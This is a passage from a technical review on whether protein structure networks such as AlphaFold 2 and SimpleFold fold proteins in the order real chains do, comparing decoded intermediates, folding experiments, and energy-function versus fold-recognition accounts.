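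### Models without a pair representation

Almost all the geometric evidence so far comes from the pair representation, but some newer models have no separate place for pairs.

*SimpleFold* (2025) uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, with no pair representation or triangle updates. The researchers trained it by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction that moves a noisy structure towards the real one. The largest version has 3 billion weights and is competitive on standard folding benchmarks. According to BLOPIG's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, SimpleFold can compare residues only through attention, which scores each pair by the inner product of their vectors. The post calls this a big concession, since removing pairwise processing from ESMFold did more damage than replacing its structure module with a trivial one.

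As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a study that decodes SimpleFold's layers. SimpleFold has no pair vectors to probe, but a researcher could instead predict the distance between residues i and j from a bilinear function of their states, h_i · M · h_j, or from the attention scores between them. Retraining the output layer for each block would also give a structure at every depth.

Steering SimpleFold could also test whether the strand direction failed in Boltz-1 because the researchers left the pair representation unedited, since SimpleFold can store pairings only in its residue vectors. If a strand direction increased strands in SimpleFold, that would support their explanation. If it failed again, the more likely reason would be that a single direction, added equally to every residue, can't specify which strands should pair.

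## Is the order across layers the order in which real proteins fold?

DeepMind's videos of AlphaFold 2's decoded blocks look much like films of a protein folding, so researchers have asked whether the order that a decoder recovers from the trunk matches the order in which a real chain folds. Most of the evidence suggests that it does not, although the results for a few small proteins are more interesting.

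### Layers, training and time

At least three different orders could be taken for "how the model folds a protein". The first is the order across the layers of a trained network as it processes a single protein. The second is the order across training, which researchers study by saving copies of the network as its weights change and comparing the copies' answers. The third is the order in time as a physical chain of atoms folds, usually within microseconds to seconds. Each saved copy of the network has its own 48 blocks, and therefore its own order across layers. The three orders need not agree.

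The OpenFold team trained its copy of AlphaFold 2 from scratch and examined the order in which the network learned protein structure. Jänes and Beltrao (2024), in *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, report that independent training runs tended to follow the same progression. The network first learned a one-dimensional version of the structure, then a two-dimensional one, then a three-dimensional one with a reasonably accurate backbone. It fully learned helices and strands only after that, although they are easier to predict from the sequence than the overall fold. The training loss may explain this order. It penalises misplaced atoms along the whole chain, so moving half a protein to the right place reduces the loss more than perfecting one helix.

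Real proteins often seem to fold in the opposite order. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) cites theoretical work in which many proteins form helices and strands first and then pack them together. The two stages that Lu and colleagues found in the trunk of ESMFold, chemistry and then geometry, don't match physical folding either, because a real chain has its charges from the moment it exists.

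Folding in nature doesn't follow a single order. Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* that a chain can fold after the cell has finished making it or while the ribosome is still adding residues. By one estimate, a third of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* fold at least one domain during synthesis. AlphaFold 2 receives the whole sequence at once, so the fairer comparison is with complete chains that refold in a test tube.

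### Eight predictors against folding experiments

Outeiral and colleagues made that comparison for 170 proteins with published folding measurements. Of these, 90 are two-state folders, which go from unfolded to folded in one step, and 80 are multistate folders, which pass through at least one intermediate. The researchers modified seven programs to output their intermediate structures, and DeepMind supplied trajectories from AlphaFold 2.

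| Predictor | One step of the pathway | Trajectories per protein |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, SAINT2 | Replacing a short piece of the chain with a piece from a known structure (Rosetta's output sampled every 100 replacements) | 10 |
| trRosetta, RaptorX, DMPfold, EVfold | Ten updates of a program that adjusts a model to fit predicted contacts or distances | 200 |
| RoseTTAFold | One refinement cycle in the part of the network that builds the structure | 200 |
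| AlphaFold 2 | One trunk block, decoded with its own structure module | 1 |

Only the AlphaFold 2 pathways come from decoding a trunk block by block. In trRosetta, RaptorX and DMPfold, the neural network first predicts the distances, and a separate optimisation program then produces the pathway. These programs' failures are therefore weak evidence about the order in which a network computes.

To compare such different pathways, the researchers applied one procedure to all of them:

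1. Identify the helices and strands in the experimental structure, and list the pairs of these elements that touch.
2. For each pair, track the fraction of its native contacts present at each step. A native contact joins two residues whose beta-carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, are within 8 Å in the experimental structure.
3. Smooth this curve and find where it rises most steeply. Count the pair as folded at that step.
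4. Look at how these steps cluster. A single cluster means a two-state pathway, and two or more mean a multistate one.

They then trained a simple classifier on the share of each protein's trajectories that looked two-state. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the number of residues alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
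|---|---|---|
| Chain length | 0.656 | 0.739 |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.612 | 0.669 |
| EVfold | 0.610 | 0.658 |
| DMPfold | 0.581 | 0.622 |
| trRosetta | 0.573 | 0.631 |
| RaptorX | 0.563 | 0.602 |
| SAINT2 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
| Rosetta | 0.527 | 0.560 |

AlphaFold 2 had one trajectory per protein, so the researchers used that trajectory's label directly, without a trained classifier, and got an accuracy of 0.613. All seven predictors in the table beat random guessing, but none beat chain length. Predictors with more accurate final structures didn't always predict pathways better. EVfold had the least accurate final structures in the 200-trajectory comparison but came second at predicting pathways.

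The researchers also tested whether the trajectories predict folding speed. For 79 two-state proteins, they correlated the point in the trajectory where folding began with the logarithm of the measured folding rate. Faster folders should start earlier, which would give a negative correlation. AlphaFold 2's correlation was −0.23, which has the right sign but is weak, and there were too few trajectories to claim significance. The correlations for Rosetta and EVfold had the wrong sign. Chain length again predicted folding better than any of the programs did.

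The last test compared predicted folding intermediates with experimental ones. In hydrogen–deuterium exchange, researchers expose a protein to heavy water. Hydrogens in unfolded regions swap for deuterium faster than those in folded regions, so the pattern shows which regions of an intermediate have already formed. Outeiral and colleagues had such data for 11 proteins and checked whether the same pairs of elements were in contact in the predictions. Only EVfold did better than chance, and RoseTTAFold did worse than chance. For seven of the nine proteins tested with AlphaFold 2, the overlap with experiment was about 0.1, meaning that only about a tenth of the pairs found in either the prediction or the experiment appeared in both. The overlap was higher for the two smallest proteins, which have few pairs to get wrong.

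### What the comparison could not show

The finding that chain length beats the predictors is solid for the group as a whole but weaker for AlphaFold 2. With 170 proteins, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, about the same as the gap between 0.613 and 0.656. AlphaFold 2's result also comes from a single trajectory per protein, and in the other programs repeated runs on one protein usually gave quite different intermediates.

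A more informative test than beating chain length would be whether length and pathway together predict more than length alone, because a pathway could carry real information about folding and still predict less well than length does. The study did not report this comparison. Its absence also weakens the positive result, since a pathway classifier might beat chance only because longer proteins produce more drawn-out trajectories.

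The procedure may also work poorly on AlphaFold 2. With a deep alignment, a fold can appear within the first few blocks. All the protein's contacts would then fall into one cluster, and the procedure would classify it as a two-state folder regardless of its real kinetics.

Outeiral and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental labels are imprecise too. Folding depends on temperature, acidity and the concentration of denaturant, and experts disagree about several well-studied proteins. The researchers changed ubiquitin's label from multistate to two-state because the database entry described a mutant. These problems would lower every method's score, including chain length's, so they can't explain the ranking.

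### AlphaFold 2 without related sequences

Chang and Perez (2024), in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a very different design. They argue that the alignment takes AlphaFold 2 almost directly to the answer, so they removed it, along with the templates. The network first predicted a structure from the sequence alone. They converted it into a distogram, added that to the pair representation and ran the network again, repeating until the structure and the confidence scores stopped changing. Each round used between 0 and 10 recycles.

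Each step of this pathway is a complete prediction that passes through all 48 blocks at least once. The pathway's order is therefore across repeated predictions, and Chang and Perez did not decode any individual layer.

They studied six small proteins whose folding is well characterised. "N-terminal" refers to the start of the chain and "C-terminal" to its end.

| Protein | Order in the repeated predictions | Experiments and simulations |
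|---|---|---|
| Protein G | C-terminal hairpin, then a misaligned N-terminal hairpin that later corrects itself | The same order, including the misaligned hairpin |
| Protein G mutant (NuG2) | N-terminal hairpin first | The mutations switch the order |
| Protein L | N-terminal hairpin, then C-terminal hairpin | The same order |
| Protein L mutant | The same as protein L, in a smoother progression | Faster folding by the same route |
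| Ubiquitin | N-terminal hairpin, then contacts with the C-terminal part | The N-terminal hairpin comes first in simulations |
| SH3 domain | Three middle strands, then the two ends | Middle strands formed and ends loose in the transition state |

Several of the experiments behind the right-hand column used ψ-value analysis. It measures whether two particular positions are already in contact in the transition state, the least stable arrangement that a chain passes through on its way to the folded form. The method has three steps:

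1. Replace two residues that are close together in the folded protein with histidines.
2. Add metal ions, which bind both histidines at once and so stabilise any state in which the two are close.
3. Measure the folding rate k_f and the unfolding rate k_u with and without the metal, and calculate

ψ = (change in ln k_f) / (change in ln (k_f/k_u))

Suppose the metal makes k_f/k_u five times larger. If the contact has fully formed in the transition state, the metal stabilises that state as much as the folded one. Folding then becomes five times faster, unfolding doesn't change, and ψ is 1. If the contact forms only afterwards, folding doesn't speed up, unfolding becomes five times slower, and ψ is 0. If folding becomes twice as fast, ψ is ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43, which means that the contact has formed partly or only in some molecules. (The older φ-value analysis calculates a similar ratio after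 a mutation that weakens a side chain's interactions.)

A ψ-value describes only the transition state, so it can show that a hairpin has formed by then but not the order of events before or after. Much of the agreement about order in the table therefore rests on computer simulations. The two experimental methods also disagree about ubiquitin. ψ-values indicate that its third and fourth strands take part in the transition state, while φ-values suggest a smaller structure near the start of the chain. AlphaFold 2's first prediction has native contacts only near the start of the chain, which is closer to what the φ-values suggest.

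The most impressive result is that AlphaFold 2 reproduced the switch in which hairpin comes first between protein G and its mutant, which have the same fold. However, the mutations were designed to make one turn more favourable. A network that had only learned which turns are common would start with the hairpin that has the better turn, without any model of how the chain moves. The two proteins L and the two proteins G also give only four yes-or-no predictions, and random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen.

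| | Outeiral and colleagues, AlphaFold 2 part | Chang and Perez |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between steps | The trunk block | The structure fed back into the network |
| Evolutionary evidence | Full alignment | None |
| Proteins compared with folding data | 170 | 6, plus a multi-domain protein |
| How they judged agreement | One automatic rule, scored numerically | Description of the structures |
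| Baseline | Chain length and random guessing | None |

The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different pathways. But Chang and Perez's design is more likely to find agreement, because they show the runs that reached the native structure with the fewest recycles. They found no general rule for choosing the number of recycles. For ubiquitin, only 2, 3 or 4 recycles led to the native structure. A researcher who didn't know that structure would have to choose between pathways by the network's confidence.

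Two other findings by Chang and Perez count against a physical interpretation. AlphaFold 2 predicted most helices in the first rounds, while in simulations the same helices fold and unfold until they pack against something. For computer-designed sequences, its predictions often went straight to the native fold, even where Chang and Perez expected an intermediate. The approach also rarely works for longer chains. Among 7,418 proteins, it came within 3 Å of the native structure for about 20% of chains under 50 residues and fewer than 5% of those over 100.

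Chang and Perez summarise the pathways as "local first, global later", meaning that contacts between residues close together in the sequence form first and bring more distant residues within reach. A real chain has a physical reason to follow this order, because joining nearby residues restricts its movement less than joining distant ones. The network may instead follow it because a contact between nearby residues depends on a short stretch of sequence, and the training data contains many closely similar stretches. The same hairpin could then come first in both processes even if they work differently.

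### A learned energy function

A protein's native structure is usually the one with the lowest free energy, so a program that could calculate the energy of any shape could predict structures by searching for the minimum. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximation of this energy function. They propose that the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right region of possible shapes, and that its later parts then move the structure toward lower energy.

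They tested this by giving AlphaFold 2 a sequence with no alignment and a candidate structure as a template, with the candidate's sequence and most of its side-chain atoms hidden. The score multiplied the network's two confidence estimates by the TM-score between the candidate and the network's output, so a candidate scored well if the output stayed close to it and had high confidence estimates. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925. The energy function of Rosetta, a long-established physics-inspired program, reached 0.760.

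Without a template or an alignment, AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. The network could therefore identify good structures that it couldn't find on its own. Memorisation of the training set probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the method also outperformed every specialised program on targets from the 2020 contest.

The score may still fall short of an energy function. It ranks compact candidates by their closeness to one native structure. An energy function would also have to give the right relative energies to unfolded chains, intermediates and alternative folds, which are needed to determine a folding pathway.

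Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested this on proteins that have two different folds. Roney and Ovchinnikov's method ranked the more stable fold higher 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, offers some evidence that AlphaFold2 represents degrees of stability. Mehta shrank and slightly blurred the weights of the first few Evoformer blocks, then extended the damage to more blocks. Ubiquitin's native contacts broke in the same order as when a chemical gradually unfolds the protein, whereas random noise of the same size destroyed the structure. But this ordering comes from one protein, and Mehta makes no claim about the order of events in time. The contacts that survive the damage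 may be those with the strongest evolutionary evidence, and those contacts could be the most stable for separate reasons.

### Recognising a known fold

The rival account is that AlphaFold matches a protein to a fold it has already learned and then refines the details. Skolnick and colleagues proposed this for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, arguing that the known structures already cover nearly all single-domain folds. Feldman and Skolnick now describe AlphaFold 3 as "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm", on the basis of what happens when the alignment changes:

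- With a badly degraded alignment, accuracy held up.
- With no alignment, accuracy collapsed, whether or not the protein had been in the training set.
- A few distantly related sequences largely restored accuracy, while near-identical ones did not.
- Unrelated sequences in the correct format failed completely.

Distant relatives are informative because they differ at most positions, so the positions that stay the same, or change together, stand out. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that the alignment activates structural knowledge stored in the weights by marking these constrained positions.

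The collapse without alignments doesn't favour this account over a learned energy function, since Roney and Ovchinnikov also expect the network to fail when it can't locate the right region. The collapse is better evidence against a simple memory of training examples, because a network that had stored each protein's structure under its sequence should be able to retrieve it from a familiar sequence alone.

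Memorizing training structures sometimes seems to be enough for AlphaFold to predict a fold. Chakravarty and colleagues collected 92 proteins with two experimentally determined folds, nearly all of them likely to have been in AlphaFold's training data. They used several versions of AlphaFold and several sampling methods to make more than 280,000 predictions, which included both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold succeeded for one of seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data.

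Their clearest case is RfaH, a bacterial protein with a C-terminal domain that forms helices when the protein is inactive and a beta sheet when it is active. Without recycling, AlphaFold 2 used the alignment to predict the sheet. Over the next two recycles, the predicted domain became increasingly helical. The researchers then gave the network each recycle's alignment separately, with recycling off, and got the sheet every time, so the alignment was not the source of the helices. When they gave it the domain's sequence alone, all 25 predictions were helical, although in experiments the isolated domain folds into a sheet. The network had apparently learned during training to associate this sequence with the helical structure.

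The OpenFold team's results show that memory is a limited explanation. According to Jänes and Beltrao, the team trained the network on sets of structures that left out whole families or included only some kinds of secondary structure, and it still generalised fairly well to what it had not seen. The network therefore probably recognises some pieces smaller than a complete fold. What it recognises may also differ between tasks. *Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* (2026) finds that coevolution between two proteins is not a major factor in how AlphaFold assembles them, and that the shapes of the individual proteins matter more.

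### What layer readings add to the dispute

Both accounts predict that the network gets a rough fold from the alignment and improves it in later blocks, so the early progress on LmrP and the distance curves in OpenFold are consistent with either. ORF8's repeated rearrangements fit a search somewhat better, but a network with only a few related sequences to work from could also switch between several known folds. Feldman and Skolnick found similar pair representations for similar folds, but any trunk that encodes distances would produce these, so the finding doesn't favor either account.

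Unfamiliar folds would be a better test. If the trunk recognises folds, a protein with a new fold should settle at a later block than one with a familiar fold and an equally deep alignment, or not settle at all. If the trunk minimises a general energy, familiarity should matter much less. The study of binding pockets in Boltz-1 made a similar comparison, but its onsets were uninformative.

Researchers could also distinguish the network's use of its input from its use of stored knowledge. *bish-bash-fold* sorts features in the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 by how they respond when the alignment or sequence is degraded. Some depend on the alignment, some depend on the sequence, and others, called model priors, reflect the network's stored knowledge. Sorting the features at each block of a trunk in the same way would show whether stored knowledge enters early, as fold recognition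 suggests.

### What a decoded intermediate can represent

A physical intermediate is a state that a measurable share of molecules occupies for some time at a given temperature, whereas a decoded intermediate is a single set of coordinates with no temperature, duration or population. There is also no way to convert a number of network blocks into a folding time. A decoded intermediate can be a compromise between several shapes, or physically impossible. Outeiral and colleagues found too many clashing atoms in roughly 30–40% of the structures along AlphaFold 2's trajectories.

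Over successive recycles, AlphaFold's prediction for a domain of RfaH changes from sheet to helix. This seems to reflect a shift in what drives the prediction, from the alignment to remembered structure, so the change is not good evidence that the domain folds as a sheet and then refolds. Chakravarty and colleagues also compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimentally characterised intermediates of two proteins. For RfaH, AlphaFold's confident hybrid structure had a hairpin where the real intermediate tends towards a helix. For the enzyme PimA, none of about 1,400 models resembled either of its two known intermediates.

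A decoded intermediate is better evidence about the network's inputs than about the order of folding. It shows which parts of a structure a decoder can recover at a given depth, and these will often be the parts that the sequence and alignment determine most clearly. These parts may also fold early in a real protein, especially if they are local, so decoded intermediates are useful as hypotheses about folding. Chang and Perez suggest using theirs to decide where to place experimental probes.

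Such hypotheses are hard to test. Wells and colleagues found only six studies that report three-dimensional structures of folding intermediates, each for a single protein. In the two studies of complete chains, the intermediate already had a TM-score of 0.77 to 0.80 against the native structure. A predictor that always returned the native structure would therefore score about 0.8 on these intermediates without representing folding. A convincing test would need to examine features that appear only during folding, such as protein G's misaligned hairpin.
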